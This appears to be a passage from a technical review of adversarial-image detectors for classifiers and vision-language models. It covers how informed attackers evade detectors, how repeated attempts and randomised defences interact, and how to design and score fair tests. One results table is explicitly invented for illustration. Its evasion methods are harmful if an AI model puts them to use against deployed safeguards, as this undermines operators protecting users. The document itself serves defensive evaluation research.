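An attacker may keep sending altered images until one works, but flagging a failed attempt can expose them first. Suppose a detector catches 95% of successful attacks, and the operator blocks an account at its first alarm. The attacker sends independent attempts until one succeeds undetected or the account is blocked. The table shows the attacker's chance of an undetected success.

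| Attack success rate | Detector ignores failures | Detector flags 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.24% |

Flagging failed attempts makes little difference against a strong attack, which succeeds after few failures. Against a weak one, it cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 20, because the attacker has to fail many times first. In practice, an operator couldn't block accounts at the first alarm, because with a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest user who sent 100 pictures would almost certainly trigger one. The operator would have to look for accounts that trigger alarms unusually often, which takes longer and gives the attacker more attempts.

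This benefit exists only if the attacker tests images on the operator's system. Zhang and colleagues mention the risk of detection as a drawback of attacks that repeatedly query the target. Their attack avoids this risk by using only public models to make the image and sending the target only the finished version, so the operator may have no failed attempts to notice.

An attack that fails on one model may succeed on another. Liu and Lao gave Qwen2.5-VL and BLIP-2 the same 147 altered pictures and the same questions. Their judge found substantial or complete disruption in 79.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers and in none of BLIP-2's. If BLIP-2's immunity is real and not a fault in the test, every one of these pictures is a failed attack for an operator who runs BLIP-2. The operator might still have reason to flag them, for example if they go into an archive that another model will read later.

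Whether an attack changes the model's answer can also depend on the user's question. An attack may leave the answer to "What animal is this?" unchanged but alter the answer to "What does the sign say?", because the two answers depend on different parts of the picture. A test that used only the first question would record the attack as a failure, so a detector that missed it would wrongly appear correct.

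### What it costs to reject a harmless image

If the model would have answered correctly despite the attack, rejecting the image loses that correct answer. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that reads traffic signs. If the car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read, it may be unable to respond on its own, and a person has to step in. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can therefore succeed just by causing rejections.

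Earlier studies of classifiers that can reject inputs had treated rejecting any altered image as free. Chen and colleagues instead assign a cost that depends on the size r of the alteration. Small alterations should be expensive to reject, because a good classifier can usually still get the image right. Large ones should be cheaper, because rejection may be the best available response. With ε as the attacker's budget, they use two cost functions:

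step: cost = 1 if r ≤ α₀·ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp: cost = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With ε at 8/255 and t at 2, the loss is 0.56 for rejecting an image altered by 2/255 and 0.06 for rejecting one altered by 6/255. The loss for accepting and mislabelling an image is always 1. The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image within the budget, averaged over all test images.

This changes the assessment of some defences, such as CCAT, a 2020 method that trains a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images and rejects images when confidence is low. CCAT rejects only 1.82% of clean MNIST digits. But for 99.3% of the test digits, an attacker can find an alteration of at most 0.02 (about 5/255) that makes CCAT reject the digit. The table gives the total robust loss on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where lower is better. CPR is the defence that Chen and colleagues propose.

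| Defence | Only rejecting clean images costs | Rejecting changes up to 0.015 costs too | Rejecting changes up to 0.03 costs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |

CCAT goes from a moderate loss to the worst possible one, while the others barely change. These figures measure how easily an attacker could provoke rejections by searching for small changes that trigger them. An ordinary failed attack would trigger fewer rejections.

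CPR searches the neighbourhood of each image for a small change that would alter the predicted class, and rejects the image if it finds one. In effect, it rejects images close to a boundary between two classes. In an idealised case, every clean image is at least ¾ε from the nearest boundary, and the classifier rejects anything within ¼ε of one. An attack that moves an image by less than ½ε leaves it outside the rejection zone, so the classifier accepts it and gives the right label. If an attack that uses the full budget of ε pushes an image across a boundary, the image lands at most ¼ε past it, so the classifier rejects the image instead of giving it a wrong label.

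The choice of cost function can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Under the ramp cost with t at 2, CPR with adversarial training has a loss of 0.133 on MNIST, compared with 0.097 for adversarial training that rejects low-confidence images. CPR tends to reject images with large alterations, which the other method can often classify correctly when the images are simple digits.

Chen and colleagues tested image classifiers on small images. The size of an alteration is only a proxy for whether the model could still have answered. For a vision-language model, a change of 2/255 may ruin the caption, while one of 16/255 may have no effect. An operator also sees only the altered image, so they can't measure the change and choose a response based on its size.

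The harm an alarm does also depends on who sent the image and what the operator does next. Refusing to answer an attacker harms no one the operator needs to protect. But a refusal does harm an innocent user whose assistant has opened a web page containing a picture that someone else altered.

An operator can also record an alarm without rejecting the image. For example, when VALD's second stage clears an image, the operator could still log the first-stage alarm. The user would get the answer, and the operator would keep the evidence of a possible attack.

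## Attackers who know about the detector

An unaware attacker tries only to fool the model, while an informed attacker knows how the detector works and also tries to evade it, which makes the attack adaptive. Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests with unaware attackers, so they are upper limits on how well a detector can do against informed ones. An informed attacker can always send the unaware attack, so their best undetected success rate is at least as high as the unaware attacker's.

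A detector can miss far more attacks when the attacker knows about it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested an older detector called Feature Squeezing, which compares a classifier's predictions before and after smoothing and similar edits to the image. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 67.2% of PGD attacks on ImageNet photographs when the attacker did not know about the detector, but only 0.2% when the attacker did. The detector scored the informed attacker's images as more normal than clean images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors they examined by tailoring attacks to each one.

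A test with informed attackers also gives only an upper limit on the detection rate, because a better attack may exist. Sometimes the results show that one does. If a detector catches a larger share of informed attacks than of unaware ones, and both fool the model equally often, the informed attacker would have done better to ignore the detector. The lower of the two detection rates is then the one to use.

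### Two tests that are hard to pass together

Yu and colleagues designed a detector for image classifiers that puts an informed attacker in a bind. It makes three measurements:

1. It adds random noise to the image and measures how much the class probabilities change.
2. It runs a small attack of its own towards a randomly chosen class and counts the steps until the label changes.
3. It does the same towards any other class.

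A high value on any of the three measures raises an alarm. Clean photographs usually pass because random noise rarely changes their label, while a deliberate attack changes it within a few steps. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector tends to leave the image just inside the wrong class, where noise can push it back out. To survive the noise, the image has to be deeper in the wrong class, but then a deliberate attack needs more steps to move it out.

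The table shows this conflict for informed, targeted PGD attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks have a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), which is often enough to distort the picture visibly. The step size is how far the attacker's search moves in each step. Each column has its own thresholds, set to give 10% false alarms.

| Attacker's step size | Caught by noise test alone | Caught by chosen-class test alone | Caught by all three together |
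|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.0% | 12.0% | 26.9% |
| 0.03 | 4.3% | 48.3% | 26.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 61.6% | 37.8% |

As the attacker gets better at passing the noise test, the chosen-class test catches more attacks. The attacker never passes both reliably, but the combined detector still misses almost three quarters of the attacks at the attacker's best step size. It is also slow, taking about 5 seconds per clean photograph. Its lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 18.7%, and Yu and colleagues advise against using it on that dataset, partly because even clean CIFAR-10 images are sensitive to noise.

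### Why a larger budget helps an informed attacker

PIP caught attacks more easily at a larger perturbation budget when the attackers did not know about the detector. This effect should reverse for informed attackers. Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within 26/255 of it, so a larger budget can never lower the best undetected success rate that an informed attacker can reach.

Suppose that fooling a model takes a change of 3/255. A budget of 4/255 leaves 1/255 to spare, and a budget of 16/255 leaves 13/255. An unaware attacker's search typically spends the spare room on making the wrong answer stronger, which often disturbs the model further and gives the detector more to find. An informed attacker can spend it on looking normal. With little to spare, the unaware attacker leaves a faint trace, while the informed attacker has hardly any room to remove it. (Real perturbations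 don't divide this neatly, since the same pixels serve both purposes.)

Yu and colleagues report that informed attacks with a small budget are much easier to detect. The table gives their detection rates for targeted attacks at a 10% false alarm rate. For informed attackers, it shows the lowest detection rate across the three step sizes.

| Attack | Attacker | Budget 0.03 (about 8/255) | Budget 0.1 (about 26/255) |
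|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Unaware | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| PGD | Informed | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| CW | Unaware | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| CW | Informed | 50.0% | 48.2% |

The small budget constrains the informed attacker, but how much depends on the step size. With the smallest steps, the detector caught 89.4% of CW attacks at the small budget and 51.2% at the large one. With the largest steps, it caught 50.0% at the small budget and 60.1% at the large one. An attacker would pick whatever works best, and the detection rate is then 15 points higher at the small budget for PGD but only 2 points higher for CW. The CW gap is probably larger than that, because a slower and more exact way of computing the gradients lowered the large-budget detection rate from 48.2% to 33.7%. The published results don't include that method at the small budget.

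Knowledge of the detector can't fully explain this result, because this detector also caught more of the unaware attacks at the small budget. A larger budget probably moves the image further into the wrong class, so the wrong answer survives noise even though the attacker never planned for that. Whether a small budget hides an unaware attack therefore depends on what the detector measures. PIP measures a disturbance that grows with the budget, whereas the noise test measures how easily the answer changes, and a larger budget can make the answer more stable.

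### Untargeted attacks are not safer to ignore

In the same experiments, informed untargeted attacks seemed easier to catch than targeted ones. At the large budget and a 10% false alarm rate, the detector caught at least 98.7% of untargeted PGD attacks, compared with 26.4% of targeted ones at the attacker's best step size. With CW, it caught fewer untargeted attacks (34.2%) than targeted ones (48.2%). The lowest detection rate across PGD and CW was 34.2% for untargeted attacks and 26.4% for targeted ones.

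The difference can't come from the aim itself, though. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can pick one and run the targeted attack, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. For attackers who know about the detector, the best untargeted attack must therefore be at least as hard to stop as the best targeted one. The 98.7% figure shows that one way of searching for an untargeted attack works badly against this detector. An operator concerned about any wrong answer should plan for 26.4% or less.

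### GeoDetect and the response profile

In 2026, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested GeoDetect against attackers who know the model, the distance measure and the rule for setting the threshold. These attackers don't know which clean images the detector will use for comparison, so they optimise against a different batch. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k for attacks on the image embedding.

| Model | Nearest neighbours, unaware | Nearest neighbours, informed | Dimensionality, unaware | Dimensionality, informed |
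|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

On ALBEF and TCL, the nearest-neighbour measure falls from nearly perfect to chance. The dimensionality score holds up better on three of the four models, but on the CLIP model with a ViT encoder it falls well below 50%, which means attacked images usually look more normal than clean ones. Both measures do better on COCO, at 68–74% for nearest neighbours and 84–93% for dimensionality. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust is too strong for the nearest-neighbour measure. For the dimensionality score, robustness depends heavily on the model and the photographs.

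Some of the dimensionality results also suggest that the informed attack was weak. For attacks on ALBEF's fused embedding of image and text, the AUC on Flickr30k rose from 74.26% with unaware attackers to 89.83% with informed ones. On TCL, it rose from 84.72% to 91.83%. An informed attacker could have used the unaware attack instead, so the lower figures are the ones to use, provided that the unaware attack fools the model as often. The comparison is inexact because the informed tests on these two models used reference batches of 32 images instead of 64 and half as many neighbours, which could have moved the scores in either direction.

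The detector based on response profiles also loses much of its accuracy when attackers know about it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far made separate attacks against it and four geometric detectors, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The figures below for attackers who don't know about the detector come from their main experiments with the same type of encoder.

| Dataset | Attack | AUC, unaware | AUC, informed |
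|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 98.87% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 99.59% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 99.91% | 76.9% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 98.02% | 86.0% |
| STL-10 | CW | 98.23% | 81.4% |
| STL-10 | Flow | 99.48% | 84.1% |

An AUC of 82.4% probably means low recall. At 5% false alarms, the normal model with equal spreads, applied earlier to PIP, predicts a recall of about 37% for that AUC and about 27% for the Flow attack on CIFAR-10. The model's predictions for this detector can be checked in only one case, where it predicts a recall of about 93% and the measured value was 92.85%.

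The response profile still beat all four geometric detectors, whose average AUC over the three attacks was 66–69% on CIFAR-10 and 65–75% on STL-10. The dimensionality score had the lowest average on both datasets, although it was usually the more robust of the two measures in GeoDetect's own test. The detectors' ranking against informed attackers evidently depends on the attacker and the images, as it does against unaware ones.

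The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far say only that the attack procedure includes optimisation against the detector. They don't describe how the attack balances fooling CLIP against avoiding the detector, or how often it still fools CLIP. Without that success rate, an AUC of 82.4% could mean that the detector catches many dangerous images, or that the attacker gave up much of the attack's effect on CLIP to make the images look normal.

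### Did MirrorCheck's randomness get a fair test?

The randomised version of MirrorCheck chooses its generator, encoders and noise at random for each image, which is meant to keep an informed attacker from having a fixed target. A fair test should give the attacker access to everything except the outcome of those random choices, and let the attack optimise for the average over many such choices.

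Fares and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the protected model and all ten encoders in the collection, and who averaged over the random parts of the detector. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and ran for 100 steps. Accuracy was close to 95% at the two lower noise levels when the detector drew three encoders, and above 98% at every noise level when it drew seven or more.

But the test used only ten pairs of an original image and a target. Even if a detector catches all ten attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, because a detector with that miss rate would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. Fares and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, which reduces random variation from the seeds but does not add any images.

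The result also looks suspiciously high. MirrorCheck detected the informed attack with over 98% accuracy on ten images. In the larger test on the same model, UniDiffuser, with 1,000 attacked images, its accuracy was about 91–92% against the unaware transfer attack with seven or ten encoders. The informed attack was apparently easier to detect than one that ignores the detector. Either the ten images were unusually easy or the attack was poor.

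The attack may have been weaker than it could have been. The model's caption consists of separate words, so gradients can't pass through it. The attacker approximated that step with a small trained network, and errors in the approximation would make the search less effective. The attack also appears to have used only one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the detector could draw others. Finally, 100 steps is few for a targeted attack that has to succeed against up to ten encoders at once. *Robust-LLaVA* allowed 10,000 steps for targeted attacks with no detector to avoid.

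A second experiment in the appendix produced less favorable results for the detector. The attacker had a different objective, and the detector used one to five fixed encoders, with or without noise in their weights.

| Encoders in the detector | Attacker knows all, no noise | Attacker knows all, with noise | Attacker knows all but one, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
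| 3 | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% | 90% |

When the attacker knows the only encoder, the detector is about as accurate as guessing, and noise doesn't help. With more encoders, noise adds 10 points. Secrecy matters more than noise when there are few encoders, but it is fragile protection if the detector uses public models. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 images per figure, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little.

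These low accuracies could also make MirrorCheck look worse than it is. Fares and colleagues found that the informed attacks got less close to their target captions than ordinary transfer attacks. If some of them failed altogether, they lowered MirrorCheck's accuracy without doing harm. The undetected success rate would show whether accuracy was low because the detector failed or because the attacks did.

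If a detector makes a new random draw for each submission, an image that it usually catches may pass on a later attempt. Testers should therefore measure how often an image passes at least once over repeated attempts, which accuracy on single submissions doesn't show. A detector that catches an image 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 40% chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts.

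### Tramèr's reduction

A tester can't try every attack, but can judge whether a claimed detection rate is plausible by using a result from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. In that paper, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a robust detector at budget ε could turn it into a robust classifier at budget ε/2. The classifier would be too slow to be practical, but it would need no further training data.

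The proof treats the detector and the model as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image x at budget ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x.

Now suppose an attacker alters x by at most ε/2 and sends the result, x'. The new classifier never rejects anything. It works as follows:

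1. It runs the system on x'. If the system accepts x', the classifier gives the system's label.
2. If the system rejects x', the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x' for one that the system accepts, and gives the label of that image.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

The classifier's label is always correct. Any image it examines is within ε/2 of x', and x' is within ε/2 of x, so the examined image is within ε of x. The system either rejects such an image or labels it correctly. The search always finds an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of x' and the system accepts x.

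For example, suppose a system is robust at 8/255 and the attacker changes a pixel from its clean value of 100 to 104. The search covers values from 100 to 108. These include the original value, and they all lie within the range from 92 to 108 where the system is never wrong. The same holds for all the other pixels at once.

It is hard for an attacker to find an image that the system accepts because there are so many candidates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, each with up to 9 options, so the number of candidates can have more than 140,000 digits. No known shortcut guarantees finding an accepted image when the system is a neural network.

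Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. CPR, the defence from Chen and colleagues, uses an approximate search for such nearby images. If computing time doesn't matter, allowing a classifier to reject images therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand.

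### Checking a claim against the reduction

The check compares a detector's claim at ε with the best known robust classifier at ε/2. It first needs the share of images on which the detector and model together hold up. Tramèr uses a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + model's error rate on clean images)

The estimate is conservative because it may count the same image twice, for example if the model mislabels a clean image and the detector also flags it. Accepting a failed attack does no harm under this definition, so the miss rate should ideally be measured only on successful attacks.

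The results claimed for one 2019 CIFAR-10 detector imply a robust accuracy of at least 75% against attacks that change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.9. By the reduction, a slow classifier would then have a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 30% at that distance. Either the detector's designers had unknowingly made a great advance in robust classification, or their detection rate did not hold against all attacks.

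Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known. He attributes this mainly to tests with fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Some of the detectors had been tested against attacks designed with knowledge of them, but those attacks were probably too weak. One detector was claimed to resist changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 7, which no detector could recognise as altered.

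The detector by Yu and colleagues is narrowly among the 12. Its worst result on ImageNet is a detection rate of 49% at 20% false alarms. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 7% at a budget of about 26/255, compared with 5% for the best classifier at half that budget. The detector by Roth and colleagues is one of the two that passed, with an implied robust accuracy of 66% compared with 79% for the best classifier. Passing shows only that a claim isn't surprising by this standard, and a stronger attack could still refute it.

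Among defences with mathematically proven robustness, detectors score about the same as classifiers facing half the attack budget. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier reached 39% at a budget of 4/255, and one such detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

The argument also applies to models that write captions, because the proof needs only a rule for which answers are acceptable. On LLaVA at 16/255, VALD caught at least 99.1% of attacked images from each of three attacks, with 4.0% false alarms. If those rates held against every attack, a slow captioner could, under any attack at 8/255, still write acceptable captions for about 95% of the images that LLaVA captions acceptably without an attack. But when *Robust-LLaVA* gave LLaVA an adversarially trained encoder, untargeted attacks at 8/255 cut its caption score from 106.8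 to 15.0. It is therefore much more plausible that VALD's recall holds for those three attacks than that it would hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

The check can cast doubt on a claim but can't refute it, because nobody has proved that a slow classifier couldn't be far more robust than today's fast ones. Tramèr thinks such a classifier is unlikely because training data currently seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. The check also needs a miss rate and a false alarm rate at the same threshold. The informed-attack results above for GeoDetect and the response profile include only AUC, which gives no useful bound.

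## Designing and scoring a test across aims and strengths

Attackers choose which attack to send, so a detector that catches one kind of attack gives little protection if it misses another. Testers should therefore try combinations of attack aim, perturbation budget and attacker knowledge of the detector, and report results for each combination separately.

### Fix the threshold before running any attack

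An operator has plenty of clean images but doesn't know what attacks will come, so the threshold should depend on clean images alone. The tester picks a false alarm rate, such as 1%, scores a set of clean images and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. A second set of clean images, preferably from another source, shows whether the rate holds. Even if the true rate is 1%, chance could easily produce as few as 4 or as many as 17 false alarms in 1,000 clean images.

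The thresholds of MirrorCheck, NEARSIDE and GeoDetect all depend on attacked images. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also report FPR95, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the attacked images. For the nearest-neighbour measure on ALBEF and ImageNet, FPR95 is 7.23% when the attack aims at the image embedding and 93.61% when it aims at the fused embedding. These figures come from two different thresholds, and an operator can set only one. The AUC for the fused-embedding attack is only 51.92%, so at the threshold that suits the image-embedding attack, recall on the fused-embedding attack would probably be little higher than the false alarm rate.

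The tester should also fix the detector's other settings in advance. Kadvil and colleagues set VALD's first threshold on clean images, but they compared different numbers of altered copies on the same three attacks used in their main results. Under M-Attack, the similarity of LLaVA's repaired captions to human ones rose from 0.398 with two copies to 0.673 with ten, the number VALD uses, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. These scores measure repair, not detection, but the detector uses the same copies. Excluding at least one attack from all such comparisons would make the test fairer.

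Another problem is that a random split can put the clean version of a photograph in one set and the attacked version in the other. GeoDetect's test pools clean and attacked images, then randomly assigns 80% to a calibration set and the rest to an evaluation set. About four in five evaluation images therefore have their clean or attacked counterpart in the calibration set. This should hardly matter for a single threshold, which can't memorise photographs, but a detector that learns from many features could memorise them.

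Memorising twins can bias recall in either direction. If the calibration set contains the clean twin of an attacked test image, the detector may learn to treat that photograph as clean, which lowers recall. If it contains the same photograph attacked at another budget, the detector may learn to treat it as adversarial, which raises recall. Dividing the photographs before attacking them avoids both errors. Huang and colleagues did this for NEARSIDE by using different photographs for training and testing.

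Another weakness of GeoDetect is that, as the paper describes it, the mean and covariance for its Mahalanobis distance come from the whole clean dataset, including the clean images under evaluation. Those images will look slightly more typical than new ones would, especially if the dataset is small compared with the number of dimensions in the embedding.

### The grid and its controls

If the detector was trained on attacks with a budget of 8/255, the tester could run an untargeted and a targeted attack at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, all on the same photographs. The tester should choose the step size and number of steps to suit each attack, and score each targeted attack's success in two ways: whether it produces the chosen output, and whether it changes the answer at all.

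The test should include unaltered images as a control, and these should go through the same resizing and file format as the attacked ones. If the tester shrinks and re-saves only the attacked images, the detector may be picking up the effects of re-saving rather than the attack.

The other control is random noise of the same size as the attack. Giving both the same per-pixel limit does not match their sizes. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a root-mean-square size of only about 4.6/255, while a one-step attack that changes nearly every pixel value by the full 8/255 comes close to 8/255. A simple solution is to shuffle the attack's own perturbation across the pixels, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the pattern.

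If the detector flags noise as often as attacks, it is probably responding to any disturbance, as Klingner and colleagues' edge detector seemed to do on street scenes. If it flags noise no more often than unaltered images but still flags many failed attacks, it is responding to something more specific to attacks.

Noise also provides a baseline for attack success. Suppose that, according to a judge, 12% of attacks changed the model's answer, but noise of the same size changed it 8% of the time. Most of the apparent successes could then be ordinary changes in wording or mistakes by the judge.

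### Running the informed attacks

The tester should run every combination of aim and budget twice, once with an unaware attacker and once with an informed one. How the informed attack balances fooling the model against evading the detector affects the result. In one of their informed attacks, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues maximise

L = L_main − ζ · (detector score)

where L_main measures the damage to the embedding and ζ is 0.1. If ζ is too small, the attack largely ignores the detector. If it is too large, the image looks normal but no longer fools the model.

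The same ζ was used for the nearest-neighbour distance and the dimensionality score, although the two have different units. The same weight can put much more pressure on one score than on the other, so the results don't fairly rank the two measures against informed attackers. A stronger test would try several values of ζ for each measure and count an attack as an undetected success if any of them works.

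They also tried a method that needs no fixed weight. It works on fooling the model at some steps and on evading the detector at others.

### Report every cell, and the worst one

Each combination of aim, budget and attacker is one cell of the grid. For each cell, the tester should report the attack success rate, recall over all attacks, recall over successful attacks and the undetected success rate. The table below shows these four measures for an **invented** detector with a 5% false alarm rate, tested on 1,000 photographs per cell against attackers who don't know about the detector.

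| Aim (invented data) | Budget | Attack success | Recall, all attacks | Recall, successes | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2/255 | 70% | 31% | 40% | 42% |
| Untargeted | 4/255 | 95% | 89% | 92% | 7.6% |
| Untargeted | 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Untargeted | 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Targeted | 2/255 | 1% | 30% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Targeted | 4/255 | 20% | 84% | 95% | 1% |
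| Targeted | 8/255 | 50% | 97% | 98% | 1% |
| Targeted | 16/255 | 70% | 99% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Average | | 63% | 79% | 89% | 6.7% |

The average recall on successful attacks is 89%, but the untargeted attack at 2/255 fools the model and escapes detection on 420 of 1,000 photographs.

Recall over all attacks is lowest in a different cell, the targeted attack at 2/255, where the detector misses 700 of 1,000 altered images. Only one of those 700 produced the attacker's chosen output, so this cell matters little to an operator worried about that output.

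The low undetected success rates at larger budgets are also misleading, because an attacker allowed 16/255 can still use the attack made at 2/255. If the attacker knows this, the undetected success rate for untargeted attacks at 4, 8 and 16/255 is at least 42%, although the table shows 7.6% or less. The tester can enter 42% as a minimum in all four untargeted cells for informed attackers before running any new attacks.

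The main reason to report the worst cell beside the average is that an average describes an attacker who picks cells at random, while a real attacker can keep using whichever one works. The worst cell may not be realistic for every operator, though. If attackers can't obtain the model's weights or a close substitute, the operator could reasonably leave out the cells whose attacks require them, as long as the published results state this.

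Published averages can hide weak cells too. Huang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 83.1% for NEARSIDE on LLaVA across three test sets. On one of them, Harm-Data, the detector caught only 43.0% of the attacks. The average also includes both clean and attacked images, so correct decisions on the clean ones partly make up for the missed attacks.

### How many successes a cell needs

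Recall over successes depends on how many attacks succeeded, which can be far fewer than the number of attacked images. If the detector flags k of n successful attacks, with p = k/n, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true recall:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

With 9 of 10 successes flagged, as in the invented targeted cell at 2/255, the interval runs from 60% to 98%, so the cell gives almost no evidence of whether the detector is good or mediocre. The interval narrows to 83% to 94% with 90 of 100 flagged, and to 88% to 92% with 900 of 1,000.

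A tester can still learn about an attack from a cell with few successes. In the same invented cell, one of 1,000 attacked images was an undetected success, and the interval for that rate is roughly 0.02% to 0.6%. The tester can conclude that this attack rarely succeeds undetected, but can't attribute that to the detector.

NEARSIDE's appendix contains a real example with exactly 100 successes per cell, because Huang and colleagues kept only successful attacks. They trained the detector at 32/255 and tested it on LLaVA at other budgets, using the D-corpus test set. The intervals below are Wilson intervals.

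| Budget | Flagged / successful attacks | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 70 / 100 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 32/255 | 442 / 500 | 88.4% | 85–91% |
| 64/255 | 89 / 100 | 89% | 81–94% |
| No limit | 98 / 100 | 98% | 93–99% |

The drop from 32/255 to 16/255 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 32/255 and 64/255 could easily be chance. Unlike in PIP's test, it is clear that the missed attacks worked, because all 30 at 16/255 produced harmful answers. That budget was half the training budget and still fairly large.

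Getting 100 successes can take a lot of computation. In the experiments by Zini and colleagues, targeted attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B at about 13/255 succeeded 9.2% of the time, so a tester would need about 1,090 attacks to get 100 successes. If each took 100 seconds, roughly the time one attack on that model's encoder took, the cell would need about 30 hours of computation. At a 1% success rate, it would need more than 11 days. It may make more sense to report such a cell's undetected success rate and leave its recall over successes blank.

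Picking out the worst cell also exaggerates how bad it is. Two aims, four budgets and two kinds of attacker make 16 cells. If true recall were 90% in every cell and each cell had 100 successful attacks, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 85%. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the worst cell on new photographs and reporting the second result.

### When attacks are rare

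Precision depends on how common attacks are, as Kadvil and colleagues found when they tested VALD on LLaVA with two different mixtures:

| Attack | Precision, 50% clean | Precision, 95% clean | Accuracy, 50% clean | Accuracy, 95% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF-ii | 96.2% | 56.8% | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| MixAttack | 95.6% | 56.2% | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| M-Attack | 96.5% | 56.8% | 97.9% | 96.2% |

In the mixture with 95% clean images, more than four in ten alarms are false, although accuracy has barely changed. If a share π of images are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

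precision = π·r / ( π·r + (1 − π)·f )

With a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 4%, close to VALD's figures, this gives:

| Share of images that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |

In the last row, a million images contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them and also flags 39,996 clean images, so there are about 404 false alarms for every attack it catches. Checking the false alarms at ten seconds each would take 111 hours.

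Whether this makes the detector useless depends on what happens after an alarm. In VALD, false alarms mainly add processing time. Its average time per image was 12.8 seconds when half the images were clean and 3.8 seconds when 95% were. With one attack in 10,000 images, it should be about 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.8 for LLaVA with no defence. An operator who rejected every flagged image would turn away 4% of legitimate requests.

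If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of all alarms to be real. The main tests of PIP, MirrorCheck and VALD each used 1,000 clean images, which is too few to show a rate that low. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need about 30,000 clean images to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms less than it would if their errors were independent. If PIP's three classifiers made independent errors on ImageNet, each at the 10% rate measured for one of them, all three would flag only 0.1% of clean images. The measured rate was 5.7%, so the same unusual photographs must often trigger all three.

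Fares and colleagues varied the share of clean images from 50% to 99.9% and report that MirrorCheck's performance improves as the share rises. They measured accuracy and AUC, neither of which measures precision, the fraction of alarms that are real attacks. When 99.9% of images are clean, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. AUC should not change with the mixture except by chance. For one fixed version of MirrorCheck on BLIP-2, they report a recall of 88.2% and a false alarm rate of 11.9%. At those rates, precision would be about 0.7% when 99.9% of images are clean.

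### What the published tests cover

The table compares the main detection tests of six detectors with the grid. "Counted" means that recall or AUC is calculated with every altered image labeled as an attack, even if the attack failed.

| Detector | Aim | Budgets | Failed attacks | Informed attackers | Images behind the threshold or classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Both | As in the original attacks; 8/255 for the main informed attack | Counted | Yes, on 10 image–target pairs in the main test | Clean and attacked |
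| PIP | Untargeted | 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 | Counted | No | Clean and attacked |
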